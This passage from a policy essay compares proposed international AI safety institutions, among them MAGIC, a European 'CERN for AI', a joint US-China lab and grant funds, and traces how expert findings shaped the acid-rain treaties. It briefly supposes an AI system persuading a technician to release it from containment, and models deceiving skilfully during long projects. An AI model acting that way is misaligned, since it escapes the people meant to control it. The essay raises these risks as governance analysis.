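Late results may also keep some value. If they kept a fifth, the large laboratory's score in the top row would rise from 10 to 28. The illustration leaves out cost and assumes the small programme's early results are real. A few researchers could compare two versions of a computing meter within two years, but they couldn't promise a theorem about corrigibility. Wallsten would revise or abandon the governance institute if its work hadn't informed any decisions after five years. A technical programme that exists because time is short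 should probably face a similar test after two years.

Even two years is too slow if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027. In that case, only joint work that can be finished within months could help, such as a single comparison of two computing meters. The Joint Verification Experiment took eight months to arrange, which suggests that such work is possible if both governments want the result.

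## Forms the institution could take

A government that wants results within two years needs a different institution from a government planning for the late 2030s. The proposals range from a laboratory with its own data centres and thousands of staff to an institute of 14 scholars who would not work directly with AI models. Others are networks, funds or associations, some of which already exist.

Proposals with the same name can differ widely. Wallsten cites a 2025 survey by Kevin Kohler of the Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, which found 14 proposals for a "CERN for AI". Some would build shared supercomputers, while others would test models for safety. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes his own version but points out that much depends on details such as whether the project would absorb existing AI companies or work alongside them. He was unsure whether he would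 keep using the term.

### An international safety laboratory

The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023 is the design closest to a joint laboratory that does only safety research. It would get access to models through agreements with developers. Unlike CERN and ITER, which belong to governments, it could also include companies, universities and charities. Ho and colleagues didn't set a budget.

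They expected the American and British governments to start the laboratory with leading AI companies and civil society groups, because these took the risks of advanced AI most seriously at the time. Other countries would join later, so that developers around the world would recognise the findings. A drawback of this order is that the founders would write the rules without China, which the laboratory is meant to include.

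The project would publish what it learned about safety. Members could jointly own inventions with commercial value, or the project could license them cheaply to members, which would give countries a reason to join. CERN does something similar. Sharing inventions this way seems a bad idea for a laboratory with rival members, though, because the inventions most worth licensing would often be the ones that make AI more capable. Each government would watch closely which of them gained more.

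A review of proposed AI institutions by the Institute for Law & AI found few sustained criticisms of joint research. One came from Kaushik and Korda, who objected to calls for a Manhattan Project on alignment. They argued that the Manhattan Project had a single goal, while in AI safety "ten thousand researchers have ten thousand different ideas" about what the goal is. Their objection is a good reason not to put one director in charge of all alignment research, but it matters much less for a laboratory with a narrow task, such as building a meter that both the United States and China would trust. The same review describes a looser design by Charlotte Stix, in which a small headquarters would coordinate affiliated laboratories that did most of the research.

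### Whether a European "CERN for AI" would add a competitor

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), the Centre for Future Generations' €35 billion plan, is the most detailed proposal. It describes an institution that would do much more than safety research. The institution would work to make AI interpretable and reliable, scale up promising methods into advanced systems, find uses for those systems, and develop hardware. About €25 billion would go on data centres. The founders would be the countries of the EU and the wider European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

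Parts of the plan would protect researchers well. Each programme would have a director with a lot of freedom, who would spend three months refining it with outside experts and then run it for five to seven years. Member governments would vote on strategy, but the laboratory's leaders would make daily decisions. Petropoulos and colleagues also want members to commit money for long periods, as CERN's founders did.

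The board, however, would consist of political representatives, and countries that paid more could have more votes. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer this to a board of scientists because they think AI has become so political that a seemingly neutral board would only push governments to use their influence covertly. That is reasonable for a board of friendly countries, but American and Chinese officials would bring every new dispute over chips to its meetings. At IIASA, whose council was made up of scientific organisations, diplomats at least had to work through those organisations.

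The plan would mostly add a competitor rather than insulate research. Petropoulos and colleagues want the laboratory to strengthen Europe's economy and security and reduce its dependence on foreign technology. One of their main concerns about admitting new members is keeping sensitive technology from "geopolitical competitors". The laboratory would also build large models. It would release the early ones openly, license more dangerous ones to approved companies, and run the most dangerous ones on its own computers for paying customers. Selling access to its best model would give the laboratory some of the same reasons to hurry as OpenAI.

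The European laboratory might not be a very strong competitor. €25 billion over three years is a little over €8 billion a year, and Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams make a race more dangerous, but a team that is far behind hardly affects the leader. The laboratory would probably be too far behind to make American companies rush. For the same reason, its safety researchers would still need to ask those companies for access to the most advanced systems.

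The plan's lower security tier may be its most useful part for rivals. Dual-use research, such as work on cyberattacks, would stay with in-house teams with very little outside contact. Less sensitive research could take place at partner universities across Europe, and institutions from non-member countries could join particular programmes under strict security rules. If the members allowed it, a Chinese university might then help study an open model. Europe could protect this research from its own industrial policy by giving it a separate charter and budget.

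The projects Europe has actually started are further from a joint safety laboratory. According to Science|Business, the European Commission intends to deliver its "CERN for AI" through RAISE, a network that links existing facilities and has €107 million in research grants at its core. RAISE helps scientists in other fields use AI, and a Commission official said that it aims to outpace the United States and China. European countries have also agreed to set up a laboratory for frontier models, with initial funding of over €1 billion. It is planned to open in the second quarter of 2027 and is meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* describes plans for a non-profit European laboratory whose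 early priorities also include capabilities such as AI agents.

Other proposals would bring in more countries for much the same purpose. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized "bridge powers" could build frontier models together. It estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. Public AI (2025) describes a similar plan modelled on Airbus. Such a laboratory would add another developer to the race, but it could also give safety researchers a fairly advanced model that neither Washington nor Beijing could withdraw.

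### One laboratory for the most dangerous work

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would end competition to build the most advanced AI by putting that work in a single institution. *Taking control* (2023) proposes giving the consortium "an exclusive mandate to conduct critical Frontier AI research" and capping computing power worldwide so that no one else could train the largest systems. Its staff would need security clearances and would work in closed buildings on an isolated network. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) also proposes contracts that would bar scientists from similar projects after they left. The consortium would share a breakthrough only after showing that the result was safe.

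In theory, this solves both problems that worried Ho and colleagues. MAGIC wouldn't have to ask companies for their secret models, because it would own the only frontier models. It also couldn't draw safety researchers away from the frontier, because all frontier work would happen at MAGIC. But the United States and China would first have to stop their companies' most advanced work and trust each other to obey the cap. MAGIC would need tools to check the cap from its first day, whereas a modest joint laboratory could develop those tools as part of its work.

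*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* also concedes that centralised safety research might be inefficient, and that many groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress. A monopoly whose members are rivals has another weakness, because a great power could leave with a copy of the best model and restart the race from a more dangerous point.

The idea resembles the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international authority a monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected that plan. Daniel Dewey, who suggested an AI version, admitted that it might be politically intractable. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* accordingly puts political feasibility first among its criteria. The second criterion is that the project should have at least a short monopoly on AGI, so that it could slow down or even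 pause for a few months while progress was fastest. Another is that no single country should end up controlling superintelligence. These aims are hard to combine because a monopoly would make control of the project far more valuable to whichever country could seize it.

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading American AI company with a leading Chinese one. It argues that because software costs almost nothing to copy, neither country could gain a decisive military advantage if the leader always gave its newest model to its rival. But each would suspect the other of keeping a better model secret. The paper therefore recommends that the two countries build the world's best lab together, so that both know they have the best model. The lab would make one base model and adapt it separately for each country.

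Goldstein and Salib also want the two countries to split the computing power for running models roughly equally, because a model isn't much use to a country that can run only a few copies. If the split covered all AI computing power, and the American and Chinese shares really are 75% and 15% of the world's total, each country would end up with 45%, and the United States would have to give up 40% of what it has. The arrangement would also collapse if a secret national project overtook the laboratory. And with only two members, the laboratory would have no third country of the kind that kept IIASA going after a quarrel in the 1980s.

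*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, bases its design for the lab's daily procedures and decision-making on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, where scientists study the most dangerous pathogens. It also considers how to protect sensitive research, prevent leaks and respond if a global threat emerges from advanced AI. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, had earlier suggested that countries allow very high-risk AI work only inside an international joint laboratory.

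The comparison is useful because scientists in high-containment laboratories accept restrictions that would be absurd in an ordinary university department. It is weaker on theft, because a virus sample has to leave the building physically, while a thief who gets into the network can copy a model from another continent. An AI system might also persuade a technician to release it, a risk that virologists don't face. Containment would make sense for studying a system that might be very dangerous, but for an open model that anyone can download, it would add cost and suspicion without protecting much.

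### Hiring people without weakening companies

Ho and colleagues fear that a joint laboratory would draw safety researchers away from the companies that build advanced AI. Even if the laboratory published many papers, its researchers might understand the newest systems less well, and the companies would have fewer experts to object when a product wasn't ready.

The move could still be worthwhile if the laboratory attracts enough people who wouldn't otherwise study AI safety, such as mathematicians and chip engineers. Suppose a researcher who moves from a company becomes 30% less productive because they no longer see how the newest models work, and each newcomer is half as productive as an experienced company researcher. If the laboratory takes five people from companies, the field loses the equivalent of 1.5 researchers, and the laboratory needs three newcomers to make up for that. The real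 threshold is probably higher, because this leaves out the harm to the companies' internal debates. The calculation is still a reason to judge the laboratory partly by how many people it brings into the field.

One remedy is to give company researchers second posts or advisory roles at the laboratory, so that they don't have to leave their employers. Wallsten describes a similar arrangement at the Santa Fe Institute, an American centre for research on complex systems. It has a small resident faculty and many affiliated researchers whose main jobs are elsewhere. A joint AI laboratory could invite engineers from OpenAI and Alibaba for six months at a time. The engineers would still have to keep their employers' secrets, so they would work together most easily on an open model or a new measuring device. MAGIC's contracts, by contrast, would deter most engineers who hoped to return to industry.

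Ho and colleagues also think the problem may shrink if safety becomes a practice separate from research and development. Financial auditors, for example, don't have to work for the company whose accounts they check. Such separation seems realistic for testing and verification, but less so for new training methods, since a researcher who wants to change how a company trains its models probably needs to be there during training.

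Pay and hiring rules also matter. Petropoulos and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had trouble finding a lead scientific adviser, while UK AISI recruited quickly because it bypassed the usual bureaucracy. The laboratory they propose would therefore need freedom from rigid public salary scales. An institution with American and Chinese members would need the same freedom, and perhaps a common pay scale so that people doing the same job earned similar salaries.

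### Access to secret models

Ho and colleagues also raise the problem that companies may not trust outsiders with their models. Besides restricting membership and dividing up information, they suggest limiting what each researcher can do with a model and reviewing results inside the laboratory.

The right limits on access to a model depend on the experiment. If a test only involves sending the model questions, the developer can cap the number of questions, which makes it harder to collect enough answers to train another model to imitate it. American companies could also make an exception to their restrictions on China for named staff at a laboratory in Geneva, without opening their services to all of China.

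Some experiments need information from inside the model. The laboratory could write the code for such an experiment and send it to the developer, which would run it on its own computers and return only the kinds of results both sides had agreed to share. The laboratory would never hold the model's parameters. However, the developer could refuse an awkward experiment or withhold an embarrassing result. A contract should therefore set out the few permitted grounds for refusal and let the laboratory make any refusal public.

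An older model may be enough for interpretability research, and it is less valuable to a thief. But at the rate of progress METR measured, a year-old model can handle tasks only about a tenth as long as the newest model can. It may be too weak to show the behaviour that worries people most, such as skilful deception during a long project. The laboratory would have to check whether its findings still held for newer models, perhaps by sending the developer a short follow-up experiment.

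Dividing up information makes it harder for colleagues to check each other's work, but a joint laboratory could partly solve this problem. A mixed American and Chinese team would design the experiment, try it on an open model and publish the code. A few people whom the developer trusted would then run the same code on the closed model. The Chinese scientists couldn't confirm the results, but they would know exactly how their colleagues had obtained them, and they could repeat the experiment on the best Chinese model.

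Companies might agree to such arrangements, since some already give outsiders access for other reasons. Google DeepMind and the French developer Mistral were among the organisations that made pledges to RAISE in October 2026. According to the Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026), pledges can include access to advanced models and computing power, and must show sustained support beyond the donor's direct commercial interests. Helping a biologist to use a model is much less sensitive than letting a safety researcher look for its faults. The White House accord of September 2026 may be more useful, because the companies that signed it have to admit outside auditors. Once a company has secure rooms and software for its auditors, it can use them for a joint laboratory's experiments at little extra cost.

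### The argument that a laboratory is a distraction

Some campaigners for binding limits on AI oppose a CERN for AI. They think the version politicians might actually fund is another company-like laboratory that tries to catch up with the leading companies, which would do little for safety. A project that paused AI development everywhere and merged the leading companies would help, but they don't expect the companies' heads or their governments to accept it. A research centre that left the companies alone would have no power over them.

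These campaigners believe that the world lacks enforcement and political will, not research. They would start with a treaty that sets "red lines", meaning kinds of AI development or behaviour that no country may allow, and then create an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They have some support from the heads of leading companies, such as Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who have both called for an international body similar to the IAEA.

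The argument is strong against the European plan and shows why MAGIC is unlikely. It is less convincing against a small laboratory that develops ways to check compliance with agreements. If a treaty banned the largest training runs, inspectors would need a trusted way to detect them, and the engineers developing it would be doing safety research, whether they worked for a laboratory or for the inspection agency. Hassabis has also called for a CERN-like body to coordinate safety research, so he evidently doesn't see the two ideas as alternatives.

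History doesn't clearly support the campaigners' order either. The Institute for Law & AI recounts that the IAEA opened in 1957, 11 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the agency its leading role, and that governments strengthened its inspections again in 1997. The ozone agreements fit the campaigners' view better, because governments first agreed on a general framework and then tightened the limits as scientists learned more. Both approaches eventually worked, but the nuclear one took 40 years.

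The campaigners' argument about attention is stronger. Few officials understand both AI and arms control, and if they spend two years arguing about where to put a laboratory, they won't be negotiating red lines. Wallsten similarly objects that the large shared facilities in "CERN for AI" proposals invite political fights over location, funding shares and control. IIASA's founders lost years to such fights, even though their institute didn't need large computers. This is a good reason to prefer joint research that scientists and agencies can begin without a treaty.

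### The network of national institutes

Governments already have a small network for joint technical work, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. Both the network and the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have dropped "safety" from their names.

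The network has no laboratory or common budget. Its members run the same tests on the same models and compare results, which shows them how much a score depends on who does the testing. The first exercise, in 2024, used an open model from Meta. Later ones tested models in several languages and then AI agents, which are harder to test because they take many steps and use other software. When members use open models, they can run the tests without special access from developers or revealing their own secrets.

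Wallsten considers the network fragile, only as durable as its weakest member. He points to the American institute, which lost its original mission, and the British one, which replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in February 2025. This seems too gloomy, at least about Britain, since the two institutes still assessed a Chinese model together in July 2026.

A network would also withstand a member's withdrawal better than a single laboratory would. If one of its ten members leaves, the other nine still have their own staff, computers and money. A laboratory that gets a third of its budget from the United States would have to dismiss people or find a new donor if the United States withdrew. The network would still lose more than a tenth of its strength without the United States or Britain, since these two have done much of the most advanced testing. It also has almost no protection from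 its members' own governments, because every member is a government body whose priorities a minister can change in a day.

China isn't a member, so the network connects the United States with its partners but not with its main rival. Admitting China fully would probably require difficult political decisions in Washington. A single joint test on an open model would be easier. Singapore would be well placed to organise it, because it is a member and has brought American and Chinese researchers together for the Singapore Consensus. Each country could run the test at home and exchange only the code and the scores.

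### China's association and its proposed world body

The most obvious Chinese partner for such a test is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Chinese experts introduced it in Paris in February 2025 as a counterpart to the national institutes. It brings together existing universities and research organisations instead of replacing them with one new government laboratory, so it is less like CAISI than readers might expect from its English name.

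Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned about AI safety in the late 2010s. Its leading figures now include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award in computing; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Yao and Xue helped steer the 2026 Singapore Consensus, so foreign researchers know them well.

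Their closeness to the Chinese government could worry an American partner, but it could also make joint research less likely to be cancelled suddenly. Jermen Gvishiani was able to help save IIASA in the early 1980s because he knew the people in Moscow who could overrule a decision to leave. An association of respected scientists with no access to China's leaders might be more independent but much less able to protect a joint project.

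Because CnAISDA is loosely structured, an American institute that wanted to run an experiment might sign an agreement with the association and then have to negotiate again with whichever member owned the computers. The institute would probably do better to make an agreement directly with one laboratory, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and ask CnAISDA for political support.

China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would have a broader purpose and a headquarters in Shanghai. Wallsten sees it as an explicit alternative to the Western-led summits and safety institutes. He notes that China's plan for governing AI stresses inclusion, national sovereignty and help for countries with less capacity. Many developing countries may find this more attractive than a network with only one African member.

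If the organisation hosted joint safety research, it would have the same problem as an American-led one. Washington would be unlikely to send its best researchers to a body founded and hosted by Beijing. A large secretariat focused on development would also have little reason to buy expensive equipment for testing chips. The organisation could still pay for researchers from poorer countries to take part in joint tests, or translate and distribute the results.

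### Grants and a small institute

A grant fund can support research in many countries without requiring researchers to relocate. UK AISI started one, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with £15 million from the British government and its partners, which included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and its first grants supported 60 projects in eight countries. Some teams could also receive computing power.

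The fund avoids several problems that would delay a laboratory. Scientists keep their jobs and don't need visas. A team in Canada can continue its experiments during a dispute between two governments. Theorists need little more than a salary and time, which a grant can provide. But the grants don't give researchers a right to study secret models, and 60 separate teams can't easily build and test one complicated piece of hardware.

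The fund is moderately protected from political and commercial influence. The British institute runs it, so Britain has the most influence over which projects it pays for. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, a fifth of the total. That share is fairly safe while other donors provide the rest and outside experts help choose the projects, but a fund that relied much more on one company would have trouble paying for research that embarrassed that company.

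A version for the United States and China could use matched grants. Each government would pay a team in its own country to work on the same question, and the teams would publish their methods and compare results every few months. No public money would have to move between the two countries. Either government could stop paying, but it couldn't take away the other team's computers or findings. This would be closer to coordination than to a joint laboratory, but it could start much sooner than one.

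Wallsten's governance institute would study questions such as whether companies' safety policies change how the companies behave, when rules make a race worse, and how far partial checks can support an agreement. It would publish an annual assessment of the companies' safety policies and investigate governance failures. Wallsten considers it a strength that its scholars wouldn't need access to secret models, since an institute that depends on companies' goodwill may avoid conclusions those companies dislike.

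The $12 million annual budget comes to about $860,000 per scholar, including the cost of editors and other staff. Wallsten's example of a permanent endowment is the irrevocable $280 million trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board. An endowment of that size would provide $11–14 million a year at a 4–5% payout, so donors could support his institute permanently for less than a hundredth of the cost of the European plan.

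He also wants the institute to be independent of any university and located some distance from political capitals. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 because it didn't fit well into the university's structure, though it was influential and had plenty of outside funding. A joint laboratory that rented space from a university might be well protected from Washington and Beijing and still lose its premises in a similar dispute with the university.

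Wallsten leaves open whether the institute should begin by studying AI from one country's point of view. RAND worked for the American side in the Cold War, yet its ideas about deterrence were useful to both sides, and the same might happen with AI. But a Chinese official would have little reason to trust an American institute's verdict on whether Chinese companies keep their promises, so at least some of the scholars should come from China.

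### Comparing the designs

The table compares the main designs. "Protection" means protection from the rivalry between the United States and China, not from every kind of interference.

| Design | Members | Budget | Model access | Security | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project | Probably the US, Britain and companies first | Not set | By agreement with developers | Divided information, internal review | Uncertain; depends on the charter and on when China joins |
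| European "CERN for AI" | European countries and Canada | €30–35 billion over three years | Full access to its own models | Two levels | Weak, since it competes with both |
| MAGIC | Must include every major AI power | Not set | Owns the only frontier models | Extremely high | Weak if a great power refuses or leaves |
| Merged US–China company | The US and China | Much of both countries' AI investment | Full access for both | Partners share everything | Weak, with no third member |
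| Network of institutes | Ten governments, without China | Each pays its own costs | Varies by institute; easy for open models | National rules | Moderate, but doesn't include both rivals |
| Grant fund | Donors and research teams | £27 million for the Alignment Project | Not guaranteed | Little needed | Moderate; teams can continue separately |
| Governance institute | About 14 scholars | $12 million a year | None | Little needed | Fairly strong, with its own endowment |

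The more expensive designs are no better protected from great-power competition. The most expensive ones own their models, which makes them valuable enough for governments to fight over, and the cheapest are safer partly because they have little to steal. No existing institution has both the American and Chinese governments as full partners in technical research.

Verification, the work that rivals most need to do together, does not suit these forms well. A grant fund's researchers would be too scattered to build and attack the same device, a governance institute has no engineers, and a European data centre would be far too large. A small specialised laboratory with 40 engineers, a modest stock of chips and a few open models would be enough. If each engineer cost $400,000 a year and the chips and other equipment cost $20 million, the laboratory would cost $68 million over its first three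 years, or about $23 million a year. With a 20% cap on each funder, the United States and China would each pay at most about $4.5 million a year.

That is less than half of CAISI's small budget, so money shouldn't be the main obstacle. The laboratory could begin as two matched teams, one in each country, and rent a building in a third country only after the teams had finished a first comparison. If the governments then fell out, each team would still have its own meter and measurements.

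## How its findings could reach national policy

Matched meters in the United States and China would change nothing until officials relied on them. If the two teams measure the same training run and their readings differ by only 2%, diplomats negotiating a limit on training runs can argue about where to set the limit instead of how to measure the runs. An expert panel can describe the comparison in a scientific assessment, a summary of research for governments, which may be read by a minister whose country has no meter. A Chinese engineer from the joint team may take a job at the industry ministry and explain to colleagues what the meter misses. American and Chinese experts can also discuss the comparison in a Track II dialogue, unofficial talks between experts from rival countries who hope to inform the official ones.

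The meter could also reach law through a technical standard. World Trade Organization rules require members to base their technical regulations for goods on suitable international standards where they exist. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to explain how they build national and international standards into their safety plans. If a standards body adopted the joint team's method, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to consider it even if California passed no new law.

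Researchers who return to their home countries may influence national policy as much as documents do. Chinese specialists who trained at American laboratories from 1984 later built the foundations of China's nuclear safeguards system, which required no treaty between the two countries. But this route is slow, and it depends on who gets the relevant jobs.

### Epistemic communities

The political scientist Peter Haas called influential expert networks "epistemic communities". In his introduction to a 1992 issue of the journal *International Organization*, he defined one as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share some values, beliefs about what causes a problem, ways of judging evidence, and a policy goal.

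Haas argued that governments facing a new technical problem often don't know where their interests lie, and that experts help them decide. If experts in several countries agree, their governments may come to want compatible things before any bargaining starts.

Haas's main evidence came from the Mediterranean, where coastal states agreed in 1975 on a joint plan against pollution. Algeria at first suspected that pollution control was a way to hold back poorer countries' industry. The plan paid for marine research around the sea, and some of the scientists it supported gained influence inside their governments. He found that the countries where this happened, including Algeria, became the plan's strongest supporters.

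Emanuel Adler's article in the same journal issue, *The Emergence of Cooperation*, applied the idea to nuclear rivals. In the late 1950s and 1960s, American strategists and scientists worked out that missile defences could make both sides less safe, because each would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. They made this argument to Soviet colleagues, partly through the Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings of scientists that began in 1957. The Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, rejected the argument when the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to him in 1967. Five years later the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

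One objection is that states listen to experts who tell them what they already want to hear. By 1972 the United States was building its own missile defence, and Soviet leaders had reason to fear that American technology would pull ahead. They might have signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for that reason alone and used the scientists' argument as a respectable justification. Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) makes a related criticism using the agreements on the ozone layer. The same data could support several policies, so it mattered a great deal who framed the data and what else was in the news.

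Both views can be right about different cases, so it helps to look for specific evidence that the experts had influence. One sign would be that a government changed its position after they spoke, contrary to what it had wanted before. Another would be that the agreement contains a number, definition or method that officials took from the researchers, but a footnote thanking the scientists isn't enough.

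AI safety researchers only partly fit Haas's definition of an epistemic community. They share a goal, but they disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control and about what existing tests can show. Engineers who work on verification fit the definition better, because they can settle many of their arguments by trying to fool each other's devices.

### From acid rain data to negotiated limits

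IIASA's work on acid rain passes this test better than most cases. Sulphur dioxide from power stations drifts across borders and falls as acid rain and snow, which killed fish in Scandinavian lakes. In 1979 countries on both sides of the Cold War signed a convention on cross-border air pollution. It set no limits, but it supported a monitoring programme with modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow. The programme estimated how much of each country's sulphur landed in every other country.

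In 1985, 21 countries agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993, but Britain, Poland and the United States refused to sign. The 30% figure was not based on how much sulphur lakes or forests could tolerate, and a uniform cut does not account for whether the sulphur lands on a sensitive lake or in the sea.

By then a team at IIASA under Leen Hordijk, a Dutch researcher, was building a computer model called RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation). It connected power stations to lakes in a few steps:

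1. It calculated emissions from the fuel each country burned. A million tonnes of coal with 2% sulphur contains 20,000 tonnes of sulphur. If 5% stays in the ash, the rest becomes 38,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, which weighs twice as much as the sulphur in it. Equipment that removes 90% leaves 3,800 tonnes.
2. It used the monitoring programme's figures to work out where the sulphur landed, on a grid of squares 150 kilometres wide.
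3. It compared the amount landing in each square with the "critical load", the most that sensitive ecosystems there could take without significant harm. Ecologists in each country mapped these loads and a Dutch centre combined the maps.
4. It estimated what each country would have to pay for further cuts, and searched for the cheapest combination that met a chosen target across Europe.

The search produced very uneven cuts. Suppose removing a tonne in country A costs $600 and keeps 0.3 tonnes off a Swedish lake, while removing one in country B costs $300 and keeps 0.1 tonnes off it. Keeping a tonne off the lake then costs $2,000 through A and $3,000 through B, so A should cut first even though its cuts cost twice as much per tonne removed.

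Negotiators on a new agreement soon learned they couldn't reach the critical loads everywhere, even with the best equipment. They settled on closing 60% of the gap between a baseline level of deposition and a critical load that would protect 95% of the ecosystems in each grid square. For example, if 2 grams of sulphur fell on each square metre a year and the critical load was 0.5 grams, the gap was 1.5 grams, and closing 60% of it meant cutting deposition to 1.1 grams.

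This was a political choice, so the researchers left it to the politicians. They could say what closing 50% or 60% of the gap would cost and who would have to pay, but not how much protecting Norwegian trout was worth to British electricity customers.

Under the model's 60% scenario, Britain would have had to cut its emissions by nearly 80% by 2000. The British government had refused even a 30% cut in 1985, but it now accepted a cut of this size with a later deadline. In the protocol that countries signed in Oslo in June 1994, it promised cuts of 50% by 2000, 70% by 2005 and 80% by 2010.

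| Country | Cut from 1980 by 2000 | Last limit in the 1994 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 83% | 87% by 2005 |
| Sweden | 80% | 80% by 2000 |
| Britain | 50% | 80% by 2010 |
| Poland | 37% | 66% by 2010 |
| Spain | 35% | 35% by 2000 |

Diplomats probably wouldn't have arrived at such different numbers by ordinary haggling, which is good evidence that researchers shaped the terms of the agreement. The diplomats had good reasons to trust the model. Each government supplied and checked its own energy data, IIASA belonged to no single side, and two British models that a task force compared with RAINS gave broadly similar results.

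The evidence that the agreement then reduced air pollution is weaker. By 2010 British emissions were about 90% below their 1980 level, well under the limit, but largely because power companies had replaced coal with gas and European Community law had already required cuts at large plants. Much of eastern Europe's heavy industry had also collapsed.

RAINS took about a decade to get from a first version to a signed protocol, which is far too slow for AI on most current forecasts. The Cold War also ended during that time, so the countries that signed in Oslo were no longer enemies, and none feared losing a military advantage by fitting filters to its chimneys. The negotiators also agreed on what counted as a tonne of sulphur. AI has no equivalent of a critical load, because nobody has shown at what level of capability a system becomes too dangerous to build. Computing power is the closest equivalent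 to tonnes of sulphur, which is another reason to begin with meters.

### The assessments of AI

AI already has two international scientific assessments. Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report after hosting the first AI safety summit in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired it since. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. They make no policy recommendations. Because a yearly report goes out of date quickly in this field, they also published two shorter updates in late 2025.

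The Chinese scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin served alongside several Americans as senior advisers for the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. But *Time* reported that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition, while China, Britain and the European Union backed it.

The International AI Safety Report's clearest effect on policy is in California. In 2025, a group of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom published a report on frontier AI that borrowed the international report's division of risks into misuse, malfunction and wider social harm. The group's advice then informed SB 53, a state law. But the borrowed idea is only a way of sorting risks, and legislators might well have passed the same law without it.

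The report's influence in Europe came through people who had worked on it. Bengio chaired one of the groups that wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Daniel Privitera, a lead writer of the report, was a vice-chair of the same group. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. This is close to the process Haas described, in which experts move from an international body into jobs drafting rules. But the European Commission might have chosen Bengio even without the report, since he is one of the most cited scientists in the world.

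The other assessment body is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, with 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Its job is to produce an annual summary report that is relevant to policy but doesn't tell governments what to do. The General Assembly scheduled the first presentation for a meeting in Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027.

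The vote to appoint the panel's members in February 2026 passed by 117 to two, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. American officials called the panel an overreach by the UN, though two Americans serve on it. No national decision can yet be traced to the panel. It may be most useful to governments that can't afford their own institute, but it will have trouble convincing an American administration that voted against appointing its members.

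A joint laboratory could help both bodies by giving them new evidence to assess. They now rely heavily on companies' own reports and on tests by national institutes. If a Chinese and an American team ran the same experiment and published the results, a panel could cite them without deciding which country's institute to believe.

### What Track II talks have achieved

The best-known Track II talks on advanced AI are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The scientists who started them in 2023 include Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises them. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, a system shouldn't help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. At the next meeting, in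 Venice, participants discussed the funds for safety and verification research. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for red lines that countries could verify.

Two months after the Beijing meeting, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised at a summit in Seoul to define risks they would consider intolerable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had started work on similar thresholds before the scientists met in Beijing, so the timing alone doesn't show that the scientists influenced the companies. The organisers can show who attended and what they signed, but not that any government acted because of it.

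The case for influence on policy is slightly stronger for the talks between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution. Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired American general, took part, and in 2020 they published a joint essay on limits to military AI. Four years later the American and Chinese presidents agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Officials in both countries had plenty of other reasons to want that, and neither government has said where the idea came from.

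These participants are still close to the official talks. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers a discussion at Brookings in October on how to make the new official dialogue practical. That month Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, also interviewed Track II participants and someone involved in China's negotiations. The resulting article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, gave a more hopeful view of cooperation than people had held a few months earlier. This is encouraging, but people who run such talks have an interest in saying the talks are about to succeed.

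When two governments suddenly decide to talk, they need people who already know each other and have thought about the details. Track II may help prepare those people, a more modest use that is easier to defend. The September agreement came together in days, with most of those details still missing.

### The official dialogue and its incident channel

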